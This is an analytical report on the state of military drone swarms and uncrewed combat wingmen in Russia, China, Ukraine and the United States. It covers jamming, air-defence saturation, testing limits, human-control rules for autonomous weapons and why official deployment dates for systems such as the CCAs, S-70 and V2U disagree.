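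The missing modem is the best evidence that Russia has used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. Without a modem, no pilot can choose or approve a V2U's target after launch. Someone could still have loaded a building's position beforehand, as with a cruise missile, but a drone sent to hit a building would have little use for software that searches for vehicles. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system, and that level of confidence seems right.

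Most of the evidence that the drones coordinate comes from observers on the ground. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region in May 2025, forming a circle before diving at vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market. CSIS says the drones left a planned mission when they detected the vehicles. It also reports that groups of six or seven fly in staggered layers, and that when air defences hit one, the others take evasive action and then regroup.

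Those accounts are consistent with drones flying as a flock, but they do not show that the drones divided targets among themselves. V2Us still carried modems at the time of the attack on Velykyi Burluk, so a pilot could have found the vehicles and sent the group towards them. No outsider has seen the original mission plan. The HUR's published findings did not cover swarming, and CSIS acknowledges that the drones' ability to recognise painted wings is inferred.

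Removing the modem made the V2U harder to jam but took away an obvious way for the drones to communicate. A drone can see through its camera that a neighbour has turned or vanished, but not that the neighbour has found a rocket launcher two kilometres away. If the later V2Us coordinate by sight alone, they can stay together and react to losses but cannot share a search, so they are a swarm only in a limited sense.

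In 2021 Kronshtadt, the Russian drone maker that promoted swarms most heavily, presented the Grom, a large drone meant to direct ten smaller ones that could swap roles in flight. In 2024 it was still showing only a revised airframe, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Ukrainian soldiers whom CSIS interviewed had seen no sign of such swarms. Russia often sends unfinished weapons to the front, so the absence of these swarms suggests that they never got beyond the concept.

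### Why most drones still have a pilot each

A first-person-view pilot steers continuously, so the drone can fly unattended for almost no time. The fan-out formula therefore gives one drone per person. To fly two at once, a pilot would have to stop steering one while it was moving fast and low over obstacles.

The most popular countermeasure to jamming is a fibre-optic cable that connects the drone to its pilot. By September 2026, 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard was using were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). A brigade that counters jamming this way has less reason to pay for software that would let its drones fly themselves.

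Cost also matters, because a swarm of ten attack drones loses ten computers and ten radios when it strikes. Bombers come back, so their equipment can be reused, which is probably part of the reason Swarmer's early groups used bombers and a reconnaissance drone. Ukraine also has many experienced pilots, and a commander who must hold a trench this week will trust them before a new program. Kupriienko accepts that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread and says it will need new training and closer work between software and hardware makers.

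Better homing is the change most likely to come first. If a pilot could lock on to a target from two kilometres away instead of 300 metres and move straight to the next drone, each attack would take much less of the pilot's time, even if the drones did not communicate with each other. Radios that work under jamming would then let the drones coordinate. In April 2026 Swarmer formed a partnership with HIMERA, a Ukrainian maker of jam-resistant radios, to integrate its radios with Swarmer's next software. One to two dozen Ukrainian companies are working on swarms.

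Swarm software could greatly reduce the number of people needed to fly drones. Each first-person-view drone now takes three to six people, so flying ten at once takes 30 to 60. If a crew of three could fly all ten, the rest could do other work, although somebody would still have to carry, arm and launch the drones. Ukrainian commanders have a strong reason to try it if they are short of soldiers. A published comparison of hits per crew with and without the software would do more to persuade them than another count of missions.

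### The S-70 Okhotnik

The S-70 Okhotnik, or Hunter, is Russia's only heavy wingman to have flown in the war. Sukhoi, which makes many of Russia's fighters, designed it as a jet-powered flying wing. It weighs more than 20 tonnes and has a 19-metre span, roughly the size of a piloted fighter. Its claimed top speed is 1,000 kilometres an hour, and its weapons bays can hold 2.8 tonnes.

Russia's Okhotnik heavy strike drone first flew on 3 August 2019, when an operator flew it around an airfield for just over 20 minutes at a height of 600 metres, according to TASS's *Russian heavy strike drone Okhotnik makes first flight*. The next month Russia's defence ministry announced that the drone had flown with a Su-57, the country's newest stealth fighter. Air Recognition's *Russia’s latest attack drone Okhotnik performs 1st joint flight with Su-57* reports that the drone flew in an automated mode, and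 that the two aircraft practised using it to extend the fighter's radar coverage and find targets for its missiles. This is good evidence that the two flew together, six years before the first American CCA flew. In its account, the ministry did not say that the fighter's pilot gave the drone any orders.

Officials then brought the delivery date forward while the programme was falling behind. Deliveries were first planned to start in 2025 (Interfax, 2020). In August 2020 Yuri Slyusar, then head of Sukhoi's parent company, told President Vladimir Putin that the defence ministry wanted them to start in 2024, according to TASS's *Russia to start serial deliveries of latest heavy strike drone in 2024*. An official of the commission that oversees Russia's arms industry repeated that date in April 2021, in TASS's *Russian troops to start receiving Okhotnik strike drone in 2024*, and added that a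 Su-57 pilot could control the drone.

After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Sergey Chemezov, head of the state arms group Rostec, promised production and deliveries of the Okhotnik in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *Checkmate and Okhotnik face trouble despite positive spin from Rostec*. Neither happened that year. In January 2024, a vice-governor of Novosibirsk, the region where the factory is, expected production to start in the second half of the year, according to Forecast International's *Russian Stealth Combat Drone Nearing Production* (2024). That would have delayed deliveries until about 2025, the date in the original plan.

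On 5 October 2024, Russia shot down one of its own S-70 prototypes near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. The drone was on a combat trial when it flew towards Ukrainian-held territory, and a Su-57 fighter pursued and destroyed it. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s $15 million stealth drone is back* suggests a malfunction or Ukrainian jamming as the cause, but Moscow has not explained the incident. Either way, evidently neither the fighter's crew nor the ground operators could turn the drone around. An uncrewed wingman needs a reliable default response to losing its control link, such as circling or flying home, and this one either lacked it or had a fault that disabled it.

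The S-70's wreck fell inside Ukrainian lines near Kostiantynivka. Russia reportedly fired a ballistic missile at it, but Ukrainian troops had already recovered the parts. Specialists found dozens of Western microchips, as well as round engine nozzles and exposed rivets that would make the aircraft easier for radar to detect. An early prototype may be cruder than the production model, so the rivets may not reflect the final design. There is no public record of an S-70 hitting a target in Ukraine, although Forecast International mentions an earlier brief deployment there.

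Russia resumed testing in 2025, when analysts spotted an S-70 in satellite images of a flight test centre in April, August and October. By early 2026 only one S-70 could still fly, according to Euromaidan Press, and Russia was keeping it away from Ukraine. Western estimates of the total number built are uncertain, but Russia cannot field a squadron with one flyable prototype, and another accident would stop the flights.

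Russia has also continued work on the piloted half of the team. A two-seat version of the Su-57 fighter, the Su-57D, first flew on 19 May 2026. According to *Russia reveals twin-seat Su-57D combat aircraft* (Jennings, 2026), the government says it is for training and command. Army Recognition's *Russia flies new Su-57D twin-seat stealth fighter* (2026) reports that command includes directing "future" S-70s, the same job that analysts expect the second crew member to do in China's J-20S. The first Su-57D may be a rebuilt prototype that an engine fire damaged in 2014. Russia ordered 76 Su-57s in 2019 but has only about 42 of all kinds, so it would struggle to spare many for drone control even if the S-70 were ready.

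A cheaper project could reach the Su-57 sooner. *Russia eyes cheap cruise missiles for its costly Su-57 stealth fighter* (Mukhina, 2026) reports a Russian patent for a folding-wing drone with a warhead, small enough to fit inside the jet. A military expert expects it to replace the more expensive Kh-69 cruise missile. The drone would not return after launch, so it would be a one-way attack drone, not a wingman. The patent alone doesn't show that anyone has built one.

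## What limits swarms and wingmen in every country

Any country's drones can lose contact with the people directing them. Russia shot down its own S-70 drone over Ukraine in 2024, apparently because nobody could turn it around. Air defences, distance and slow testing also hold back American, Chinese and Russian programmes to different degrees.

### Crowded and jammed links

Drones that share a radio channel have to take turns transmitting. Suppose each drone broadcasts its position ten times a second and each message takes a thousandth of a second. Fifty drones would occupy the channel half the time, and a hundred would fill it, leaving no room for orders or pictures. Engineers could cut the updates to one a second, but a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers 42 metres in that time, so its neighbours would have to keep further away. Splitting the swarm into groups also reduces the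 traffic, though each group then receives less information about the others.

Jamming usually favours the defender, because an attacking drone flies towards the jammer and away from its operator. In open air, radio power falls with the square of distance, so a signal from a jammer one kilometre away reaches the drone 100 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Hills and the curvature of the Earth can cut the link even without jamming. CSIS calls this dependence on a continuous link the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Drones flying close together send signals to one another over only short distances, so a tight swarm may keep its own network after losing contact with its operator.

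Losing satellite navigation is a separate problem. In 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit spent four days in Alaska testing long-range attack drones for Artemis, a project to find cheap models that can hit targets despite jamming. Defense-Aerospace's *Alaska Trial Exposes GPS Jamming Vulnerabilities in U.S. Attack Drone Programs* says the testers first flooded the civilian and military satellite bands with noise, then added spoofing, which feeds a drone realistic false signals. One drone, Red Dragon, lost track after about 90 seconds and crashed. Another, Sender, passed fifty yards beyond its target. Trent Emeneker, who leads several of the unit's autonomy projects, told reporters that the United States was "just really far behind", according to ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused*. Position errors would be more harmful in a swarm, because drones with different errors cannot divide a search area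 or keep a safe distance by exchanging coordinates.

The Drone Dominance trials of early 2026 tested links on many more drones. Twenty-five companies flew about 800 sorties at Fort Benning, including a ten-kilometre mission beneath pine trees, which weakened the radio signals more than the organisers had intended. Zoldi's *Fly, Rinse, Repeat* reports that some of the best performers were fibre-optic drones and that many successful attacks used automatic homing. The winner, Skycutter, scored 99.3 points, about 12 more than the runner-up, according to DefenseScoop's *British company tops leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. Its drone can be controlled through a fibre-optic cable (Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game* (2026)). However, the trees only weakened the signals, whereas an enemy would also attack them.

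The organisers planned to make the second round closer to war, with heavy jamming, loss of satellite navigation and missions using several drones at once. They also planned to score how easily one person could manage more than one drone. The share of drones that hit their targets in those conditions would be better evidence than any result from Fort Benning.

Cables and onboard autonomy each solve part of the jamming problem. A cable prevents jamming, but it can snag, its drum adds weight, and the drone cannot circle back for a second attack, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners*. The winning drone reportedly costs about $1,500 with a cable and night equipment, compared with as little as $300 for the simplest daytime version. Onboard autonomy needs no link, but without one an operator can't confirm that the drone has found the right target.

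Neither restores the network between drones, which a swarm needs. Without it, a hundred drones that home by themselves may all attack the same tank. Wingmen are less vulnerable to jamming, because a jet has room for antennas that aim a narrow beam at the fighter, and a jammer off to one side has trouble disrupting that beam. Neither American CCA has proved this in public.

### Fifty drones against four launchers

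Air defences run short of time before they run short of anything else. For example, four launchers that each need ten seconds a shot and can reach an attacking group for sixty seconds can fire 24 shots in total. If 80% of those hit, the launchers would stop about 19 drones from a group of 50, and about 31 would get through. Only about one drone from a group of 20 would get through, because the crews could fire again at those they had missed. Once the group is larger than about two dozen, every additional drone gets through.

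This calculation assumes that the crews never waste two shots on one drone and that all 50 drones arrive in the same minute. Coordination mainly helps the attacker make the drones arrive together. If they came in five groups of ten, a minute apart, the launchers would have 24 shots for each group and would probably stop nearly all of them.

It also matters what each shot costs. If the defender's missiles cost $1 million each, 24 of them cost $24 million, while 50 LUCAS drones cost $1.75 million. A defender with cheaper weapons can afford more of them, and that changes the result:

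| Defence against 50 drones arriving together | Shots | Drones stopped | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four launchers, 80% accurate | 24 | 19 | 31 |
| Eleven cheap launchers, 80% accurate | 66 | Nearly all | Fewer than one on average |
| Eleven cheap launchers, 50% accurate | 66 | 33 | 17 |
| Four launchers, 80% accurate, after a microwave weapon disables half the group | 24 | 44 | 6 |

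Microwave weapons could bring the largest change because one pulse can hit many drones. The American company Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas weapon at Camp Atterbury in Indiana on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) reported that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. Army Recognition notes that the weapon also works on autonomous and fibre-optic drones, which jamming cannot stop, because it attacks their electronics.

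The maker itself reported the result, although officers from several American services and foreign countries watched. Microwaves also weaken with distance, drone makers can add shielding if they accept the extra weight, and a pulse could disable the defender's own drones. Each shot is cheap, but the machine is expensive enough that few depots or airfields are likely to have one soon. Unmanned Airspace's *Epirus’ Leonidas defeats 49-drone swarm with one electromagnetic burst* puts the Army's July 2025 contract at $43.6 million.

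Guns fire cheap ammunition but have a short range. A gun with a range of two kilometres has 48 seconds to engage a drone approaching at 150 kilometres per hour, and 14 seconds if the drone is flying at 500. If it needs five seconds for each target, it can deal with nine of the slower drones or two of the faster ones. Interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, can meet an attack much further out. But if each has its own pilot, stopping 50 drones in one minute takes close to 50 pilots, so the defender has the same labour problem as the attacker. Software that divided the targets among the interceptors would solve this problem by making them operate as a swarm.

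Good defences still let many drones through when the salvos are big enough. At the 90% interception rate reported for Ukraine in mid-2025, about 530 of the Shahed-type drones that Russia launched that October would have got past. The more defences a country buys, the more drones an attacker needs, and the Pentagon is trying to buy them faster. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to shorten the Pentagon's approvals for weapons that shoot down drones.

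### Distance, bases and upkeep

Drone Dominance tested its first drones over a distance of ten kilometres, and its target for some later models is 20 or more. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. These drones need a truck, ship or aircraft to bring them within reach, and the carrier is bigger, more expensive and easier to hit than the drones. A LUCAS drone has a range of roughly 500 miles, so it could reach Taiwan from Okinawa, about 400 miles away, but not from Guam, about 1,700 miles away.

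Geography favours China in a war over Taiwan, since its larger drones could cross the strait from the mainland. If it attacked Guam, China would face the same problem of distance as the United States. In Ukraine, crews can launch small drones from a few kilometres behind the front line, which is one reason to be careful about applying that war's lessons to the Pacific.

Wingmen can fly much further but need more on the ground. Apart from rail-launched types such as the original Valkyrie, they need a runway. All of them need fuel, spare parts, weapons, loading crews and a secure way to load mission plans and software. A squadron of 24 wingmen, each carrying two missiles on each of two daily flights, could fire 96 missiles a day, and replacements would have to reach an island airfield that the enemy was also trying to hit. Planners can spread the aircraft among many small airfields, but each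 then needs its own stocks and crew. The Ghost Bat's refuelling trial on Rota was meant to help with this kind of dispersal.

The US Air Force plans to save money by flying its wingmen little in peacetime, so ground crews will practise less and some faults will stay hidden until a war.

These costs have to be weighed against the advantage of having no crew to rescue when a wingman is lost. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, according to CSIS.

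### Software that changes faster than its tests

A small number of flawless tests can't show that a drone is highly reliable. If a program completes *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 flights therefore takes about 3,000 flawless flights. The 800 sorties at Fort Benning averaged about 32 per company, so a drone that succeeded in all 32 could still fail about one time in eleven.

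Those trials are also evidence only for the software version that was flown. Military users have good reason to retrain learned software on fresh data from the front, because enemies change their camouflage, vehicles and jamming. But Wood and Hamilton (2026) argue in *Winning by the Rules* that small changes to the training data can alter a program's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. In a swarm, each drone's behaviour also depends on the others, so an update that is harmless in one drone may cause problems when fifty fly together.

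Wood and Hamilton do not think cutting rules will help much, since the delay comes from the nature of the software. They propose that legal and military advisers work inside defence companies during development, so that reviewers see problems early rather than sending back a finished product. The advisers would help only when the company asked, which makes the idea inexpensive and easy for industry to accept. But a company in a hurry could leave them out of the decisions that need a second opinion.

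Safety limits like the X-62A's protect the aircraft but do much less for people on the ground, because software can obey every flight limit and still target the wrong vehicle.

### Rules on human control

The United States has the most detailed public rules on autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must normally approve a weapon that selects its own targets before it is developed and again before it is fielded. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from these approvals, and so are supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too large or fast for people to handle alone.

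The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programme managers, but it imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* then gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or weakened human judgment (Gallego (2026)). The deadline was 3 September, but the government had not published a new text by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (谭 (2026)), so the 2023 version was still the public policy.

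CSIS wants the revision to cover the software that commands drones as well as the drones themselves. Under its definition, an orchestrator that chose targets for a mixed fleet would count as an autonomous weapon even if every drone only followed orders. That would close a gap, but it could also subject the Pentagon's most ambitious swarm software to the review it now mostly avoids.

China supports only a narrow ban on autonomous weapons. In a paper for the United Nations talks in 2022, it described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A swarm that its operators can recall appears to fall outside that description. PLA Daily insists that AI cannot replace commanders, but that is doctrine, and outsiders cannot check how units apply it.

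In November 2026, after a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the summit confirmed the agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" is a weak condition, because it would cover an officer who sends a swarm to search an area an hour before it attacks.

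International talks have produced nothing stricter. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed passages from a non-binding UN text, including one that would have had people review AI-identified targets before a strike, according to Xinhua's account of a Washington Post report. The 128 countries in talks two months later could act only by consensus. They agreed to keep talking until 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

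These rules do not seem to be delaying deployment. People are meant to decide on strikes by both the CCAs and LUCAS, so neither should need the directive's senior review. The delays on record have other causes, such as late suppliers, unfinished software and uncertain funding. Russia appears to have fielded the V2U without any comparable public review, yet its Okhotnik is years behind schedule.

The rules may limit what drones can do even where they cause no delay, because a semi-autonomous drone that loses its link before anyone has approved a target has to hold its fire. If the Pentagon decides that its swarms must be able to attack anyway, those weapons will need both senior approvals, and Wood and Hamilton expect the time pressure to be greatest for them. The Air Force and DAWG would then have a reason to care how quickly officials can finish a review, which they do not have with the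 present aircraft.

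## Where the deployment dates diverge and why

The last column of this table gives each date's rung on the maturity ladder, from a prototype flight (1) to use in combat (7).

| System | Official date, and who gave it | Earlier or competing date, if known | Independent estimate or evidence, if any | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FQ-42A and FQ-44A, as a usable force | End of the decade (Helfrich, US Air Force) | – | No dated estimate; the average for major US weapons would give 2035 | 6 |
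| FQ-42A and FQ-44A, as a fleet | At least 500 in service by 2032 (Meink, US Air Force) | Over 100 on order or delivered by 2029 (Kendall) | – | 5 |
| MQ-28 | 2028 (Australia's contract with Boeing) | – | – | 5 or 6 |
| MQ-58 | 2029 (US Marine Corps) | Around 2030 | – | 5 |
| US Navy wingman | Around 2030 (US Navy) | – | Less mature than the Air Force's and Marines' programmes | 5 |
| Valkyrie for Germany | 2029 (Airbus, the seller) | – | – | 5 |
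| French drone for the Rafale | 2033 (French defence ministry) | – | – | 5 |
| GJ-11 | In service by November 2025 (Chinese air force film and state media) | – | At an operational airfield by late summer 2025, in satellite images | 5 |
| Atlas swarm | None | – | – | – |
| S-70 | Production from late 2024 (a Russian regional official) | Deliveries in 2025, then 2024, then 2023 | One flyable prototype in early 2026 | 4 |
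| Replicator | Thousands of drones by August 2025 (Hicks, Pentagon) | – | Missed, by an unknown margin | 5 |
| Drone Dominance | Over 200,000 drones by 2027 (Pentagon) | – | – | 5 |
| LUCAS as a swarm | Demonstration in autumn 2026 (Shield AI) | – | No public result by early December | 2 |
| V2U | None | – | In combat from February 2025 | 7 |

The GJ-11's 2025 date is based on a claim that some aircraft have reached a unit, while the CCA fleet's 2032 date is a target for 500 aircraft. The seven-year gap in the second column therefore doesn't mean that China is seven years ahead of the United States.

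### Five reasons the dates disagree

Sources can agree on a deployment year but disagree about which version of the aircraft will be ready. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, says Block 3 of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat represents initial operational capability (IOC), while the Australian defence site EX2 says Block 2 will form its basis. Australia has ordered nine operational Block 2s but only one Block 3, which is a prototype. If Block 2 is enough, a unit could reach IOC in 2028. If IOC needs Block 3, with its internal weapons bay and beyond-line-of-sight datalink, Australia will have to order more aircraft, and the date will move past 2028.

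In February 2026, Boeing's Glen Ferguson expected the MQ-28A to fly missions for the Australian air force in 2028 and the whole system to be ready "in the next three years", which runs into 2029, according to Shephard Media's *Boeing’s MQ-28A targets key 2028 date as Block II ground tests begin* (2026). In the Australian Department of Defence's announcement, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles spoke only of the drone's "growing potential" to deliver an operational capability.

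American officials also used the same number for two different milestones in June 2026. Meink, the Air Force secretary, said the programme would "procure" over 150 CCAs by the end of the decade. On the same day Helfrich, who runs the purchase, told reporters that "we have to deliver 150-plus" by then, according to DefenseScoop. Helfrich's target is stricter, because an aircraft ordered in 2029 might not arrive until 2031.

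Officials also have budgets to defend and rivals to deter, which gives them a reason to pick the early end of an honest range of dates. The U.S. Air Force called the CCAs a "powerful deterrent" in its contract announcement, and a date deters a rival only if the rival believes it and thinks it is worryingly soon. In September, three months after the 150 figure, Meink set the target of 500 by 2032, although Congress had not yet approved any money to buy CCAs. DefenseScoop reports that in the same speech he promised 100 successors to the Reaper by 2029 and tens of thousands of cheap cruise missiles by 2030.

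The new target may reflect real planning, because the Air Force had been reviewing its numbers since at least March. But in the months between the two statements, the public saw only one missile shot and the first aircraft leaving the factories, which is weak support for more than tripling the target. The officials who set such dates are also seldom still in office when the dates arrive. Kendall, whose target was for 2029, left in January 2025.

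Companies tend to favour dates that help them sell. Trimble's *Lockheed CEO Revives CCA Debate Over Combat Readiness Timing* reports that James Taiclet, Lockheed Martin's chief executive, told analysts in October 2024 that the first CCAs would be strictly experimental and that combat would wait for Increment 2. The Air Force calls the same aircraft "combat capable". Lockheed had lost Increment 1 six months earlier and could still bid for Increment 2, so it stood to gain if customers thought Increment 1 unimportant. Both Increment 1 aircraft have since fired missiles, which is evidence against Taiclet's claim, though the targets were digital.

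Northrop Grumman and Kratos, by contrast, promised the Marine Corps a "low risk, expedited path" to a wingman and cited more than 20 successful flight demonstrations (Aviation Today, 2026). Their development agreement is worth $231.5 million (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Marines want the first conventional take-off version in 2029 (The War Zone, *First USMC MQ-58 Valkyrie CCA Drones To Arrive In 2029*), but their leaders acknowledge that significant work remains, including on command and control (Aviation A2Z, *US Marine Corps Pushes Valkyrie Drone Toward Combat Readiness*, 2026).

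The contract came about six months later than Kratos had expected. Defense Daily's *Marine Corps Awards Northrop Grumman MUX TACAIR Contract* attributes the delay to the government shutdown that ended on 12 November 2025. The shutdown can explain only part of the delay, because it began in October and Kratos had expected the award around mid-year.

Analysts of China often have only pictures to work from. Inside Unmanned Systems' *CCA Moves Force Multiplication & Affordable Mass Closer to Reality* inferred from the 2025 Beijing parade that China was "ramping up CCA-compatible fighter squadrons". More than a year later, the Chinese commentator Song Zhongping said that genuine AI wingmen were "not yet a reality". The first estimate implies that a force was forming in 2025, and the second puts it after 2026. Song's is better supported, because a parade is weak evidence of a working force. But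 an analyst who waits for unedited film of a J-20S directing a drone could recognise a Chinese wingman force years late.

Secrecy widens the range of possible dates, both earlier and later. The Air Force had kept much of its CCA strategy out of public view since at least 2023, according to Defense Daily. A LUCAS swarm may have reached the second rung in 2026 if the planned demonstration took place in secret, or may not reach it until 2027 or later if the demonstration was delayed.

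Secrecy also hides failures. Outsiders learned that Russia had lost control of an S-70 because the wreck fell on the Ukrainian side of the front. If it had fallen a few dozen kilometres to the east, Russia could have kept the loss quiet. The lack of reported failures from China makes Chinese dates look firmer than they are.

### Past promises and the 2026 audit

Other drone programmes have a poor record. Britain cancelled Mosquito, its attempt at a cheap wingman, reportedly because of cost and efficiency. The US Army shelved a reconnaissance drone called FTUAS after seven years of development. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones when Hicks had promised thousands.

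The closest precedent for the US Navy's wingman is the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed jet that Boeing is building to refuel fighters from aircraft carriers. Its initial operational capability is two and a half years late, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Officials blamed trouble building the first test aircraft and getting parts approved. A machinists' strike then delayed the test aircraft line by an estimated seven months. The programme reported its first flight in April 2026 and won approval to start production a month later, almost two years before it expects to finish developmental testing. GAO warns that this overlap could raise costs and cause more delays if tests reveal faults.

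The MQ-25 is one of 104 costly programmes in GAO's 2 July 2026 assessment. Among the largest of these, the average time from programme start to initial operational capability (IOC) has risen to more than 12 years. The 43 programmes that have reached IOC took 132 months on average, while the 17 that have a public date for reaching it are expected to take 149 months.

Even 149 months is probably too low. Two of the programmes GAO examined closely had officially delayed IOC by more than a year. Six more had no current IOC date because they were working out new ones. Another eight had delayed the steps that lead up to IOC, such as operational tests or the decision on full production. GAO doubts that programmes can meet their planned IOC dates when the time between these steps keeps shrinking. If a programme plans to finish testing in 2027 and reach IOC in 2029, and testing slips by a year, it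 can keep the 2029 date only by doing two years of work in one.

Managers can also protect a programme's date by cutting work. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* describes an Air Force hypersonic missile whose managers cut the planned test flights from seven to five and still had "effectively zero margin" in the schedule.

Fast-track programmes have had trouble too. The Pentagon's middle tier of acquisition is meant to produce a prototype or fielded weapon within five years. Of the 40 programmes on it between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technology. Eight of those are still on it, and seven have not matured their technology. The F-15EX fighter, which began with proven technology, reached full-rate production within five years. GAO recommended that fast-track programmes start only with mature technology or develop immature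 technology separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

GAO published no assessment of the CCA programme. It left out classified programmes and some others with sensitive information, but did not say whether this was why it left out the CCAs. It also drew up its list of programmes in April 2025, before the Air Force had ordered any CCAs.

The averages are therefore useful only for comparison. The Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril in April 2024. Adding 132 months to that date gives April 2035, and adding 149 gives September 2036. The Air Force's goal of an operational capability by the end of the decade allows 68 months if the decade ends in 2029, about half the average for finished programmes. The comparison is unfair to the CCAs, because the average includes much larger projects such as warships and satellites. Even so, a programme would have to be exceptional to finish in half the average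 time.

### What "four months early" bought

The Air Force awarded the CCA production contracts on 17 June 2026, two weeks before GAO's assessment appeared and four months ahead of schedule. The early award is the best single piece of evidence against applying GAO's average to the CCAs. Helfrich was already giving the programme's end-of-decade date when the companies had just finished their detailed designs (Shephard Media's *US Air Force aiming to have CCA operational by end of the decade*), and the Congressional Research Service has repeated it since. The date has not changed even though a major milestone was reached early, which is a better reason for a stable date than the ones GAO criticises.

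The contracts were awarded four months early, but the first purchase still depends on Congress. Helfrich said the order for the first lot would come as soon as Congress approved the fiscal 2027 budget, according to DefenseScoop. That fiscal year began in October, when the contracts were originally due, and Congress had still not settled the budget in late November. If it does so in mid-February 2027, the first order will come four months after the original contract date, a delay equal to the time saved by the early award.

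Some of the gain is real, however. General Atomics said in June that manufacturing was well under way, and Anduril finished its first production-line aircraft in July. A long budget delay would do more harm in 2027, when the companies will need firm orders to hire workers and buy parts for later aircraft.

A squadron also needs software and a ground control post as well as aircraft. The software company that the Air Force picks in summer 2027 must have met the IOC criteria by then, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The portable ground control post is a separate programme, and the Air Force finished the first evaluations of its prototypes only in August 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command. If, for illustration, the aircraft, software and control post each had an independent 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all three would be ready on time would be only 51%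 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A programme can therefore have about an even chance of being late overall even when each part is likely to be on time.

### Taiwan and the year 2027

Much of the urgency behind these programmes comes from a warning that China might threaten Taiwan by 2027. Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, gave senators that warning in March 2021, when his command was asking Congress for billions of dollars for Pacific defences. China's leaders had already made 2027, the centenary of the PLA's founding, a target for military modernisation.

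In February 2023, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said Xi Jinping had told the PLA to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan successfully, but had not necessarily decided to invade in that year or any other. The Pentagon's December 2025 report on the PLA likewise says China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

People misuse the 2027 date mainly by treating an order to be ready as a plan to attack. They also tend to assume that the PLA will meet it. The order is an official target, like Meink's 2032, and deserves the same scepticism, particularly because the PLA has been purging its commanders. Readiness to invade also does not depend on drone swarms, since planners could judge the PLA ready because of its missiles, ships and aircraft while Atlas was still being tested. The date is therefore a useful warning for defence planners, but it gives almost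 no indication of when Chinese drones will coordinate in combat.

Independent forecasts of swarms in a Taiwan war are scarce. Pettyjohn, Dennis and Campbell's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, studies how each side might use drones if China attacked, and what the United States and Taiwan should buy. It is more useful for deciding purchases than for estimating dates. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus have questions on whether China will invade by a given year. To estimate the chance of a war with swarms, a forecaster would also need the chance that the PLA had fielded them by then. Chances of 10% and 50%, for example, would give a combined chance of 5% if the two events were independent. They probably aren't, since leaders with better weapons may be more willing to use them.

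The most useful outside assessments of the present suggest that swarms will arrive slowly. RUSI has seen no large-scale use of them in Ukraine. The PLA has lagged by a year or more in adopting tactics from that war, so even if Ukrainian units proved large swarms in combat during 2027, the PLA would probably not adopt the tactics before 2028. China might develop its own tactics sooner, though even the maker of Atlas is cautious about mixed swarms.

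If a war began at the end of 2027, the United States would have chosen its main CCA software only a few months earlier. Most of its 200,000 cheap drones, if they had arrived, would each need a pilot and lack the range to cross the Taiwan Strait. China would have some GJ-11s and perhaps a few Atlas launchers. On the public evidence, both sides would rely mostly on mass launches and individually controlled drones rather than large swarms.

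### The best cases for early and late

The strongest argument for early dates is that the CCA programme avoids the practices GAO blames for delay. According to CSIS's *The Department of Defense’s Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the 2024 contracts paid for "production representative test articles", so the companies were testing something close to the final product. Helfrich says the production aircraft are fundamentally the same as the prototypes. The programme also has two competing builders and can replace its software.

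The Navy's Orca, a large underwater drone, is about five years behind schedule. GAO reports that the Navy had no rights to Orca's software and depended on Boeing to change it. The Air Force could avoid this dependence because it owns the standard that connects its drones to their software.

Helfrich also plans to start with a minimum viable product, the simplest version that is useful to a squadron, and to improve it with operators' feedback, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen*. GAO recommends the same approach and finds that few programmes follow it. This approach makes an early IOC easier to reach, partly because the first version has to do less. An air force that declared IOC in 2029 with drones that could only carry extra missiles would have kept its promise, but pilots who expected help with jamming and scouting would have to wait.

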